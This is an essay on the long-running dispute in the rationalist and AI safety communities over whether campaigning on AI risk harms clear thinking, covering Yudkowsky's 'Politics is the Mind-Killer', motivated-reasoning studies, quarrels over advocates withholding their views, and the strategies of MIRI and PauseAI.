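# The dispute over advocacy and truth-seeking in the rationalist and AI safety communities

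## The 2007 warning about politics and the turn to campaigning in 2023

The dispute over advocacy and truth-seeking, now almost twenty years old, is about whether people who campaign for a cause can keep thinking clearly about it. It takes place within two overlapping groups. The rationalist community consists of the people and institutions around LessWrong, an internet forum whose members try to reason more accurately and correct their own biases. The AI safety community works to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Much of its debate happens on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Both groups put unusual weight on what they call epistemics, meaning how well a person or group forms, tests and corrects beliefs.

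Many members also think that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, and that governments should act on it. Some of them therefore turn to advocacy, which means trying to move the public or policymakers towards a chosen policy through protest, media work, lobbying or election money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, was a research organisation for most of its history and now campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. PauseAI, a protest and lobbying movement that began in 2023, calls for an international pause. Members disagree about whether advocacy damages the habits of thought that the community came together to protect, and if so, whether the damage is large enough to matter when the alternative may be saying nothing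 about a risk of extinction.

### The 2007 essay

Both sides keep returning to Yudkowsky's *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), a short essay published on Overcoming Bias, the blog from which LessWrong later grew. He argues that in the societies where human brains evolved, politics determined who lived, who died and who got sex, wealth, allies and reputation, and being on the wrong side of an argument could be fatal. In his view, people who argue about the minimum wage today respond with the same adaptations, though almost nothing of the kind is at stake for them. He offers no evidence for this account and treats it as obvious.

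The behaviour he wants to explain is easier to recognise. "Arguments are soldiers," he writes. Once people know which side they are on, they feel obliged to support every argument for it and to attack every argument against it, since conceding a point feels like stabbing their own troops in the back. People who weigh evidence evenly in their working lives as scientists can lose the habit as soon as an issue has a Blue and a Green position. (Blue and Green, the names of rival chariot-racing factions in the later Roman Empire, are the forum's stand-ins for any two political camps.)

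Yudkowsky's example comes from artificial intelligence. Researchers in nonmonotonic reasoning, the study of default conclusions that new information can overturn, had a standard puzzle: Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so is Nixon a pacifist? The puzzle illustrates a conflict between two default rules, and any other conflicting pair would have worked. Yudkowsky asks what choosing Nixon added, apart from stirring up readers and making Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses. He suspects that whoever invented the puzzle could not resist a dig at the other side. He advises people teaching a point about science or rationality to take their examples from outside contemporary politics, and to use Louis XVI and the French Revolution if the point is inherently political.

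That is a fairly modest rule about teaching and discussion. Yudkowsky calls politics an important domain to which individuals should apply their rationality. He says he is not asking anyone to be apolitical, or even to adopt Wikipedia's neutral point of view. He thinks writers should discuss attempts to ban evolution from schools if their topic concerns them, but without blaming the whole Republican Party. The essay does not address whether a person who has already reached a conclusion should lobby for it.

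### From advice to norm

Readers took the essay as a judgment on politics in general, not only as advice about choosing examples. LessWrong's *Politics Is The Mind-Killer* page, whose editors include Yudkowsky, describes the essay and its companions as being about the ways "politics damages our sanity". By 2012 the phrase had reached the newspapers. Gene Healy, a columnist at the Washington Examiner, quoted it to support the claim that politics makes people worse, and a LessWrong user reposted the passage under the title *EY "Politics is the Mind Killer" sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com*.

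Some members objected. *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer*, a LessWrong post from January 2012, proposed relaxing the forum's stance on political speech somewhat, on the ground that the norm had expanded beyond the essay's intent. One commenter agreed that it had but still defended the norm. The commenter predicted that a separate politics thread would not contain the problem, because people would start labeling one another Blue or Green there and the labels would then distort discussion and voting on every other topic. This prediction depends on members remembering who took which side, so it applies at least as well to campaigning, where people take sides publicly.

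The fuller challenge came in July 2014, when *Politics is hard mode* proposed a replacement slogan borrowed from video games. It opens with objections from Miri Mogilevsky, who had seen the original phrase used as a sneer in comment threads before she read the essay. She pointed out that tribalism turns up everywhere. Psychologists, for example, had recently taken sides over failed replications with no party politics involved. She also argued that if people may discuss politics only with those who are "already rational", and nobody is, then each of them must reason about it alone, without help from the people best placed to correct them.

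The post adds that a ban on politics is hard to apply fairly, because people tend to see the status quo as apolitical and objections to it as political. By that standard, asking a company to stop training a larger AI model is political, but training the model is not. The post argues that "hard mode" would keep the warning while allowing for degrees, and would be less likely to make rationalists and effective altruists seem to dismiss every political intervention out of hand.

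Yudkowsky added that "national politics as seen on TV" would often have expressed his meaning better. He was suspicious of people who treat it as the top priority, but for a different reason. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's advice to "pull the rope sideways", which means looking for policies that two large opposing camps aren't already fighting over. This is a point about effectiveness and gives no reason to think that politics harms anyone's reasoning. It also loses much of its force on an issue where no camps have yet formed, which was roughly the position of AI risk until 2023. Much of the later quarrel is easier to follow if the complaint that politics is ineffective is kept separate from the complaint that it harms reasoning.

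The best reply to the new slogan came from a commenter under the post, who argued that politics gives people little feedback on their mistakes. A player who fails at a hard video game finds out at once, as does a driver who shuts his eyes and hits a tree, but someone whose judgement politics has ruined can spend a lifetime thinking that everyone else is wrong. The commenter, who had the readership figures for the blog Slate Star Codex, also reported that the median post there on rationality or transhumanism drew around 3,000 views, a post on race and gender 8,000, and the angriest political pieces 16,000. The commenter concluded that if the taboo were relaxed, politics would crowd out the foundational work. Someone in the thread answered that a community whose catchphrase amounts to "boo politics" will drive away the people who know how to handle political trouble when it arrives.

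### Do political subjects distort reasoning?

Experiments on people today cannot settle the evolutionary story, but they can test its main prediction that people should read the same numbers differently depending on which side the numbers support. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results and asked what it showed. Some saw a table on whether a skin cream made rashes better or worse, and others saw one on whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that banned concealed handguns. Both tables used the same numbers, and the researchers swapped the column headings so that each conclusion was correct for some participants.

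The table is easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024) gives a version in words: among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75; among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Readers notice 223, the biggest number, and conclude that gun control raises crime. The right comparison is between proportions. Crime rose in about 75% of the cities with gun control and in about 84% of the others, so the cities with gun control did better.

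In the experiment by Kahan and colleagues, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. When the data concerned skin cream, skill with numbers helped and political outlook made no difference. When the data concerned handguns, people did better if the correct answer suited their politics, and this gap was wider among the most numerate (45 percentage points) than among the less numerate (25 points). The researchers' explanation is that numerate people stop at the quick reading if it pleases them, but do the division and find the error if it threatens their side.

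This result became famous, and if true it would be bad news for a community of quantitatively minded people who go into politics. But the estimate was imprecise, with a 20-point difference between the two groups and a margin of error of 16 points either way. It also hasn't held up well in later research. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning in general but no more of it among highly numerate people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted one successful independent replication, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results.

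The original researchers had suggested that failed replications used unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the panel was suitable. They kept the numbers in the table and divided the participants among five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Numerate people were more accurate whether or not the answer suited their politics, but the gap between the two cases was as large for them as for everyone else. On gun control alone, the bias appeared only among less numerate people, the reverse of the original finding, though those subgroups were small.

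The 2007 warning therefore holds in a weaker form. Political loyalty does bias how people read evidence, but an effect of nine points is much smaller than the term "mind-killer" suggests, and being good with numbers seems neither to increase the bias nor to remove it. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) found a partial remedy, using a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Explaining to participants how to do the calculation barely helped, but printing the percentages in the table reduced the bias substantially. Much of the bias therefore seems to arise when reading the data takes effort, and questions about AI policy seldom come with the percentages already calculated.

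These experiments bear only indirectly on the dispute over advocacy. The participants were members of the public who looked at a table for a few minutes. The critics of campaigning have in mind people who take up a cause, speak for it for years and come to depend on its allies, and none of the experiments followed such people.

### What a one-sided report is worth

Even an advocate who reasons well in private and never says anything false can leave an audience less informed than it thinks it is. Yudkowsky made this argument in *The Bottom Line*, published the same year as the mind-killer essay. It contrasts a curious inquirer with a clever arguer. The inquirer examines two boxes and then writes down how likely it is that one of them holds a diamond. The arguer takes money from a box's owner, writes the conclusion first and then gathers reasons for it, so the argument is evidence only of which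 owner paid more.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, his sequel, turns this into a problem about a coin. The coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both cases equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing them, the probability is 8 in 9. If the speaker was listing every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 1 in 17.

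A variant is closer to campaigning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten independent pieces of evidence about a claim. Each is favourable with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, and a listener starts out thinking the claim is 50% likely to be true.

The first reporter picks one piece at random and reports what it shows. If it is favourable, the odds on the claim rise by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the listener should raise their probability from 50% to 60%.

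A second reporter looks through all ten for a favourable one to pass on. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.9999, if the claim is true, and 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.994, if it is false. The ratio is about 1.006, so the listener should move only from 50% to roughly 50.15%. A listener who mistakes this reporter for the first will move to 60%, even though everything in the report was accurate.

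Because the second reporter searches for one favourable item and passes on only that, the listener doesn't learn how many of the ten pieces were favourable. A listener who knew should be 69% confident if six were favourable, but only 31% confident if four were.

Yudkowsky warned against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore whatever one dislikes, and campaigners can fairly quote him. People who already know the best case for their own side have heard both sides once they hear the opposing case, and an awkward fact is still a fact whoever brings it up. He also allows that two opposed arguers, as in a courtroom, come close to replacing one honest inquirer, at least when a question has only two sides. The danger of filtered arguments is greatest for people who are hearing about a subject for the first time and from only one side, as most of the public was with AI risk in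 the spring of 2023.

### The statements of 2023

Until then the community had found the norm easy to follow, because a forum about reasoning didn't need to discuss gun control or the minimum wage. But AI was central to the community, and within about ten weeks three public statements made it a political issue.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME at the end of the month that he had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide shutdown of large training runs, and said states should be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre from the air. On 30 May the Center for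 AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did many of the field's leading academics.

Yudkowsky, who had told rationalists in 2007 to keep current politics out of their lessons, was now asking governments to adopt a drastic policy. This did not contradict his 2007 essay, which forbids little. But the essay's title had become a slogan with a broader meaning, and community members invoked it. On 6 April 2023 a commenter in LessWrong's thread about the TIME article was already linking to *Politics is the Mind-Killer*. A December 2024 post about a new communications job at MIRI, titled "Communications in Hard Mode", linked to it as well.

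The statements of 2023 raise three separate worries about campaigning, which the critics' word "politics" is too broad to distinguish. The first is that advocates will withhold their real beliefs, as Yudkowsky's refusal to sign the pause letter suggests. An advocate who privately wants a shutdown may publicly ask for a six-month pause because it sounds reasonable. The second is that short statements leave too much out. A sentence of twenty-two words can reach people who will never read a technical argument, but it omits every qualification and proposes no policy. The third is that loyalty to allies will affect what campaigners believe. A campaign needs partners and money, and a campaigner who starts by not objecting to a partner's bad argument may end up believing it.

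## Withholding beliefs in order to be taken seriously

Suppose an adviser thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and has twenty minutes with a legislator's aide to argue for a licensing rule for large models. An AI taking over the world sounds like science fiction, so the adviser talks about terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, or about what China might do with it. The adviser says nothing false, but people usually lead with what worries them most, so the aide concludes that experts mainly fear misuse. When someone else says that AI may end human life, that person sounds like a crank, because none of the sensible visitors mentioned it. If the aide later learns what the adviser really thought, the aide has reason to distrust the adviser's other statements and the adviser's colleagues.

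When worried advisers keep quiet, a legislator can badly underestimate how many of them are worried. In a hypothetical case, ten of a legislator's twenty advisers privately expect a catastrophe, but only one says so. The legislator initially assumes that each adviser has a 50% chance of being worried and that a worried adviser would speak up 90% of the time. The chance that an adviser is worried and silent is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the chance that an adviser is silent for any reason is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. The legislator therefore thinks a silent adviser has about a 9% chance of being worried, when in fact nine of the nineteen silent advisers are, or 47%. The error comes entirely from overestimating how often worried advisers speak up. A legislator who knew that they nearly always keep quiet would learn almost nothing from an adviser's silence.

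People rarely admit to choosing their arguments this way, but Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the White House on AI, described doing so to the interviewer Rob Wiblin. In his public writing on one question, Ball had stressed innovation and the spread of the technology. He believed those arguments, but he used them because they suited his audience at the time. His actual motive was a long-term concern about power. Ball wasn't campaigning about extinction, but the effect on readers is the same, because they could have refuted every argument he published without addressing his reason for holding the view.

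### The 2023 quarrel over lying

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, turned this complaint into an accusation of lying in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They had heard too many people argue that stopping progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system roughly as capable as a human at most tasks) would be great but is infeasible, so one should push for something feasible. These people added that anyone who sounds too extreme loses influence, so one should be tactical without stating outright falsehoods. Leahy and Alfour called this lying whenever it predictably leaves people with false beliefs, whatever the intention.

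Leahy and Alfour mainly criticized support for responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company commits in advance to stronger safeguards, or to a pause, once its models reach certain abilities. They said that people who privately wanted a full stop were praising these policies in public, and that companies could then present a stop as a fringe demand. The Overton window is the range of policies that someone can propose in public without sounding extreme. Leahy and Alfour told people who felt stuck inside it that they *were* the window, because they thought each person's silence made a stop sound more extreme and so kept others silent.

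Some replies disputed the facts. Leahy and Alfour had claimed that many people in AI safety privately believed that all AGI progress should already have stopped, and that without a stop there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying. One commenter answered that many of the people they criticized expected measures short of a pause to bring the risk below 10%, in which case their support for those measures was sincere. Under Leahy and Alfour's post on the EA Forum, another commenter compared the people criticized to someone who wants a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15 because it might pass, which is honest as long as the campaigner doesn't hide the preference for $20.

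The comparison works better for policies than for beliefs about danger. Bargaining over wages is familiar, so a voter who hears "$15" can guess that the campaigner would like more. A minister who hears a request for safety audits has no similar reason to guess that the person asking expects human extinction.

Other replies concerned the word "lying". Alfour defended it in a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, where he defined a lie as "anti-information", anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. By this definition, omissions count and people can lie by accident. He made exceptions for private life and for the murderer who comes to the door asking where your friend is. Commenters asked who was supposed to predict the error, since listeners who saw it coming would discount the statement. One commenter, who knew a good deal under contract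 or in confidence, couldn't tell which answer would be honest when that knowledge had shaped their opinion. A commenter on the original post had pointed out that people who never hear about someone's weekly iron supplements also end up with a false belief, though it would be unreasonable to count the omission as a bad sort of lie.

A more usable standard, the "onion test", came up in a later thread. Speakers pass if their audience would not be surprised to learn what they had left out. Nobody would mind the omission of the iron supplements, but a legislator would mind a great deal on learning that an adviser on AI risk had not mentioned expecting extinction. One commenter still found the test too weak, because people can pass it while choosing their evidence to persuade, as Yudkowsky's clever arguer does. The commenter wanted speakers to intend to inform.

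Alfour also wanted people to face some social consequences for lying, which assumes that the community can tell who is lying. But the easiest people to attack are those who have stated their views publicly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had been unusually open about the risk of catastrophe, and a LessWrong commenter complained that Conjecture was using his statements to attack his company's policies, which gave other company heads a reason to say less. Another commenter replied that company heads ought to speak plainly on a matter this grave whatever the consequences, which is probably right but doesn't remove their incentive to say less.

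### Why people in Washington keep quiet

Olivia Jimenez gave the best defence of the quiet advisers, though she had once made Conjecture's complaint herself. She had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and had since moved to Washington. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), a dialogue with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, she said that takeover and extinction take a long time to explain, and that many steps of argument separate them from the policies she was recommending. So she was often tempted to mention them briefly and move on to whichever true point was closest to the listener's existing views, such as terrorists or bioweapons. She had also heard second-hand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after they raised extinction.

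Habryka mostly accepted that, since his own contractors and donors misunderstood his work all the time. Jimenez was harder on herself, and thought that people like her were misleading officials through tone as well as content. She called this the missing mood. A typical briefing says that AI has great potential and great risks and that government should balance innovation with safety. Each part may be true, but the briefing doesn't sound like it came from someone who thinks we might all die. She doubted that officials who put "catastrophic risk" in a press release took a 10% chance of catastrophe seriously.

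Advisers also have a reason to want others to keep quiet. A commenter under Leahy and Alfour's post, who had interviewed policy workers while evaluating a grant, described what those workers call "poisoning the well". Enthusiastic newcomers meet congressional staff, propose a licensing regime and embarrass themselves, so when an established group brings a similar proposal six months later, the staff already associate it with amateurs. The commenter thought the effect was real, and that it led policy workers to pressure one another into saying the same moderate things, which leaves nobody trying to move the Overton window. The commenter admitted having perhaps a thousandth of the policy workers' experience of government.

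Dodging a direct question about a belief is harder to excuse than failing to volunteer it, and Habryka thought Jason Matheny, then head of the policy research institute RAND, had dodged one. He wrote that a Senate committee had asked Matheny how concerned it should be about catastrophic risks from AI, and that Matheny had answered "I don't know".

The official U.S. Senate transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-25* (March 2023), makes the case look weaker. Senator Gary Peters mentioned "apocalyptic, scary stories" and asked all three witnesses what risks AGI poses and how likely it was in the near future. The first left the likelihood to her colleagues. The second said AGI did not keep him up at night. Matheny said "I do not know", called it a really hard question, and listed measures worth taking whether AGI was near or far, including third-party audits and tracking where large amounts of computing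 power go. "I do not know" is a natural answer to the question about timing, but he did not answer the question about risk or challenge the previous witness's dismissal.

Earlier in the hearing, Matheny had spoken readily about China and engineered pathogens. That fits Conjecture's description of an adviser who talks about misuse to avoid stating his real concerns, but it also fits someone who is mainly worried about pathogens. Habryka's charge depends on what he thinks Matheny privately believed.

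Habryka had stronger grounds for his complaint about hidden affiliations. He had heard from several people in Washington that effective altruists were recruiting one another into policy jobs while asking everyone to play down how well they knew each other. He accepted secrecy where society is plainly unreasonable, as with gay people in hostile places or dissidents under a dictatorship. But he thought the public had good reason to want to know who was connected to whom after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a huge fraud in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's main donors and an active lobbyist. Habryka feared that officials who discovered the network would respond with something like McCarthyism.

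Jimenez decided to answer honestly when asked and never to ask others to downplay a connection, but she left people free not to bring it up. Politico had recently published articles about the network in Washington, and as far as she could tell, the exposure had hardly obstructed anyone's work. This was one insider's impression soon after the event, but it suggests that the quiet advisers had overestimated how much harm openness would do.

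Neither Habryka nor Jimenez considered Conjecture especially candid. Habryka said the company had pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI because they would damage its relations with the labs. Jimenez had heard a somewhat different account.

### MIRI's decision to be blunt

Jimenez wished that MIRI would be louder, so that people who distrusted the moderates had somewhere to go besides Conjecture. MIRI was already moving that way. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought it very unlikely that researchers would learn to control smarter-than-human AI in time, and the public and policymakers had been far more receptive to the idea of extinction than it expected. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, then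 the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought the policy effort was very unlikely to succeed, but he gave it better odds than the other plans he knew of.

One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI's real advantage was research, and that government advisers and company decision-makers lacked solid technical arguments more than the public lacked philosophical ones.

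Gretta Duleba, the communications manager, set out the details in May in MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy*. MIRI's goal is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Until they agree, MIRI asks governments and labs to build an "off-switch", the international controls that would let them halt development later. The main audience is policymakers and their staff, followed by their advisers, especially in national security, and the general public, whose opinion elected politicians care about. Duleba also wanted to keep talking to technical experts, because only they could hold MIRI to a high standard.

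Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, but she declined for three reasons. Plenty of organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private, so nobody was making the blunt case publicly. She believed that audiences are tired of political manipulation and notice it, and she thought a watered-down message could never produce measures as drastic as the ones MIRI wants. The strategy also limits how MIRI may persuade people. She was looking for writers who "know how to restrict themselves to valid arguments", and found them hard to hire. MIRI would not organise protests, because they didn't suit its strengths and others were making progress with them. She did not suggest that protest damages anyone's reasoning, and some of her colleagues protest in their own time.

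Two of her three reasons are predictions about what will work, so her case for candour depends partly on its results. In a thread under the strategy, a commenter objected to MIRI's claim that misaligned AI will kill everyone, arguing that an AI might well keep some people alive, for instance because it cared about them slightly or could gain by trade. Duleba found most such scenarios implausible, and said that discussing the more exotic ones, like aliens buying scans of human brains, didn't seem "a useful way to spend weirdness points". Another commenter pointed out that she had just rejected advice to hoard credibility by not seeming weird. A second defender of MIRI's wording said that if its staff thought a few survivors likely, they wouldn't be comfortable saying "everyone". Leaving out these scenarios is a much smaller omission than hiding a fear of extinction, and most listeners would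 hardly care, but Duleba justified it partly as the quiet advisers justify theirs.

### Sincerity and calibration

Matthew Barnett, who has since co-founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, wrote the most probing reply to the strategy. He praised its plain speaking and believed that MIRI meant what it said, but he thought MIRI was wrong. He estimated that several people there put the chance of doom this century above 80% without a global pause, while he put it below 20%. He complained that MIRI rarely makes new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe it expects, so nobody can check whether its confidence is justified.

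Sincerity means reporting your real degree of belief. Calibration is the match between how confident you are and how often you turn out to be right. Someone who says "95% sure" a hundred times, means it every time and is right sixty times is sincere but badly calibrated. An organisation that withholds none of its beliefs can still mislead the public if it is badly calibrated. Calibration is usually tested against a long record of scored forecasts, but extinction happens at most once, so the test has to rely on intermediate predictions.

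MIRI's defenders answered that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Anyone can predict that Stockfish, a chess program, will beat a human, even though nobody can predict its moves. Barnett replied that the comparison assumes a two-sided contest between humanity and an AI that wants to win, which is the point in dispute. Another commenter observed that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where the asteroid will be next month.

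Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose views are close to MIRI's but less extreme, made the better point that if two theories predict the same things until the last moment, neither is more falsifiable than the other, and Barnett's optimism is as untested as MIRI's pessimism. That seems right, but it leaves both sides relying on their prior judgement, which is a poor basis for near-certainty in either direction. Barnett accepted that Kokotajlo himself had made detailed forecasts. MIRI had published at least one, a 2023 poll in which most of its researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI. That forecast could turn out wrong, but it covers only when AGI will arrive, not what it will do.

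Candour does make the problem easier to fix. A commenter on the January update worried that if researchers soon appeared to make progress on controlling AI, MIRI would lose so much credibility that it could never change its message. The reply was that MIRI should say what it thinks anyway, and that if it proves wrong, people *should* trust it less on other subjects. An adviser who hides a belief avoids that loss of trust, and nobody learns how reliable the adviser was.

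The objection returned in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) called it the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom and criticised its evidence. They have an interest, since their critics say that the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. But the book's title states a certainty, and readers can reasonably ask what supports it.

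### Does candour work?

Soares thinks many advocates fail because they seem embarrassed. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), published on MIRI's site, he argues that if you act as though it is shameful to believe that AI will kill us all, listeners notice and treat you accordingly. He argues that they are more likely to take the threat seriously if you act as though it is obvious and serious.

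Commenters then discussed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A defender of Soares's view thought its supporters should have talked explicitly about extinction, and that even the word "risks" was a little cowardly because it suggests an unlikely outcome. A sceptic said they knew nobody who spoke timidly to elected officials for the reason Soares gave. Another question in the thread was who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, since the companies and investors lobbying against it certainly wouldn't have. Growing AI capabilities also complicate nearly all the evidence on this question. One commenter said Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Habryka had made a similar concession in 2023, when he credited that year's public statements with moving policy but said the same words might have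 drawn ridicule before ChatGPT.

MIRI's own results are mixed. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Mitchell Howe reported a missed launch date for the new website and many false starts at being both approachable and precise. For 2025, he planned to publish on time even when the team was "less than fully satisfied" with the wording. The book, which LessWrong helped to promote, became a New York Times bestseller. The fundraiser that followed was the strongest in MIRI's history, but it raised only about $3.4 million, 56% of its $6 million goal. In June 2026, MIRI reported that the fundraiser and further large donations had roughly tripled its reserves, and that it planned to hire with more confidence. It has since started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis. These results show that blunt speech can attract readers and donors, but not whether it persuades legislators.

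ControlAI, a campaign group that had earlier worked on deepfakes, briefs legislators directly on the risk of extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. By February 2026 it claimed to have briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers and to have 112 supporters. A critic counted only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among those supporters, and noted that an ordinary motion about AI had attracted 33 signatures. A lawmaker also risks little by adding a name. Nobody briefed a comparable group of lawmakers on misuse alone, so the figures can't show that frankness worked better than tact would have. They are still evidence against the fear that talk of extinction makes campaigners look ridiculous, because if that were generally true, ControlAI would have struggled to find even a dozen politicians willing to support it.

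An experiment on climate science is relevant to the same fear. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed American adults one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of findings to an endorsement of a particular policy. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and stayed high in the other five versions, including one in which he called for limits on power-station emissions. Advocacy in itself did not measurably harm his credibility, but one unwelcome proposal did. Calling for a worldwide halt to frontier AI, which is a far bigger request, might do so too.

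## Short messages and uninformed audiences

Even campaigners who hide nothing, as MIRI tries to do, may have room only for a slogan. Critics of campaigning say that a slogan can't express uncertainty, and that people who know little about AI can't catch a campaigner's mistakes, which removes much of the pressure to be accurate.

Raemon's *You Get About Five Words* (2019) gave the community its shorthand for how little a message to a large audience can convey. Two colleagues who talk for three hours every working day, at 100 words a minute, exchange about 4.3 million words in a year, which is enough to explain almost anything. As the audience grows, the limit shrinks to a book and then to a blog post, and anyone who wants thousands of people to act together can expect only about five words to get through. Raemon admitted to making up the numbers and later told critics that only the order of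 magnitude mattered.

One critic pointed out that Walmart coordinates more than two million people. Another, commenting on the EA Forum version, *You have about Five Words*, thought that at least a thousand effective altruists had read the same book's worth of material. But Walmart trains its staff and effective altruists choose to read for years, while a protester addresses whoever walks past.

Habryka was more worried about what persuading strangers does to the persuader. In 2022 he wrote that a community that spent most of its time on something like political advocacy would quickly go insane. He thought young people especially should not spend their first few years in the field convincing others, because that is a terrible setting for engaging honestly with the ideas. Someone asked why the community couldn't give up a little integrity to win power and regain the integrity later. One answer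 was that people who have become slightly less sane also care slightly less about their sanity, so they are more willing to make the same trade again.

The pressure to be accurate disappears when few readers can spot an exaggeration. Suppose, for illustration, that an accurate leaflet persuades 4 readers in 100 and an exaggerated one persuades 6. If people who spot the exaggeration walk away, the exaggerated leaflet does worse only when more than a third of those it would have won over can spot it. Most of them could at an AI conference, but hardly any could on a high street, so a campaigner there who keeps whichever leaflet persuades more people will drift towards exaggeration without deciding to mislead anyone.

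### PauseAI's case for the slogan

Holly Elmore gave PauseAI's fullest answer on the EA Forum in 2023. She had spent a decade in effective altruism, organising at Harvard and then working at the research group Rethink Priorities, before she left to organise protests and later run PauseAI US. She argued that people in AI safety had put nearly all their effort into working inside companies and governments and had neglected outside pressure. The public seemed ready for such pressure, as YouGov found in the week after the pause letter of March 2023 that 58% to 61% of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and found 51% support.

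Elmore wanted a global, indefinite moratorium on frontier models, with developers having to prove that a system was safe before they built it. She thought advocates should communicate the spirit of a law and leave the details to legislators. She chose the slogan "Pause AI" partly because she thought it was hard to misread in a dangerous way, whereas people could take "Align AI" or "Regulate AI" as support for many different policies, some of them harmful. She did name one serious danger in the policy itself. If governments limited computing power while algorithms kept improving, the first large training run after a pause could produce a sudden jump in ability. She thought this risk was manageable, but a slogan is too short to explain it.

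That autumn the LessWrong user jacobjacob brought Holly Elmore together with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, for *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles had taken a sign reading "Careful Now" to a protest because he wasn't sure what else he could fully endorse that would fit on a sign. He said it felt almost dishonest to yell for a policy when he saw at least a 20% chance that it would make things worse.

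Elmore replied that protest is much closer to normal speech than to a scientific paper, and that in normal speech nobody qualifies every statement. A listener who hears "Pause AI" learns that AI is dangerous and that something can be done, but doesn't learn a detailed policy. In her view, the slogan sacrifices specificity, but an unspecific statement can still be true. When jacobjacob joked that she could use the remaining three of her five words to add "but not sure", she called it a terrible idea.

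Elmore is right that ordinary speech leaves out details. Someone who shouts "Stop!" at a driver about to hit a child doesn't need to add for how long, because both of them can see the child. Without that shared background, a short message can be misunderstood, as Elmore's was at her September 2023 protest at Meta. Her message was that the company should not release its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone run it. She thought this was simple and was astonished by how much it confused people. One person on Twitter implied that she was being racist, supposedly because she thought foreign companies couldn't build such models themselves.

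Miles's deeper worry, which was close to Habryka's, was that advocates phrase something persuasively, forget why, and end up believing the distorted version. He compared careful thinking to making semiconductors in a clean room, and politics to mud wrestling. He saw three options: keep to the truth, do what works, or switch between the two. He distrusted switching because he doubted that people could keep the modes apart. Elmore thought they could. She found rationalists paranoid about this, as if one lapse meant they could never sincerely seek truth again, and it reminded her of her own struggles with obsessive scruples. Neither had evidence beyond introspection. By the end, Miles had moved towards thinking that the rationalists' reluctance to consider advocacy was a failure of rationality, though he was "not completely sold".

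### Strict standards and the example of environmentalism

In spring 2024, Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in the United Kingdom, explained on the EA Forum why he had joined the group. A commenter was willing to protest only alongside people with clear, reasonable demands about catastrophic risk. Miller answered that this meant attending only small protests. He said a movement could have the most scrupulous standards in history and find recruiting ten times harder, or it could welcome people with other worries. He leaned towards welcoming them but said he was quite uncertain.

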